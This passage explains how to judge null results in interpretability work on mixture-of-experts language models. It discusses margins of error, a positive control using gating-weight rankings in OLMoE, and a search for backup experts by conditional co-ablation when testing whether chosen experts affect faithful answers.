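The last row is a null result, and its value depends on the margin of error. If the measured fall is 2 points, a margin of 3 rules out a true fall of more than 5, while a margin of 15 rules out very little. Engmann and colleagues are careful about this in their null result on usage statistics. Their intervals extend about 0.14 standard deviations either side of each estimate, so small effects are still possible.

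As a positive control, they also tested the ranking by gating weight on the exact token. With the same number of tokens and the same procedure, its interval in OLMoE's last layer ran from 0.09 to 0.37, which excludes zero, so their test could detect an effect. A positive control for the faithfulness test could be to suppress a much larger set of experts already known to reduce faithful answers in the same model. If even that had no effect on the score, the null result for the chosen 20 would be little evidence that those experts don't affect faithfulness.

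Backup experts could also produce a null result. The researchers can look for them with the method of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, keeping the 20 experts suppressed and checking which others now matter more. If the search finds none and the positive control works, the null result is good evidence that the model doesn't need the chosen experts to follow a document. Increasing the chosen experts' weights might still make more answers faithful, in which case they can support the behaviour even though the model doesn't need them for it.
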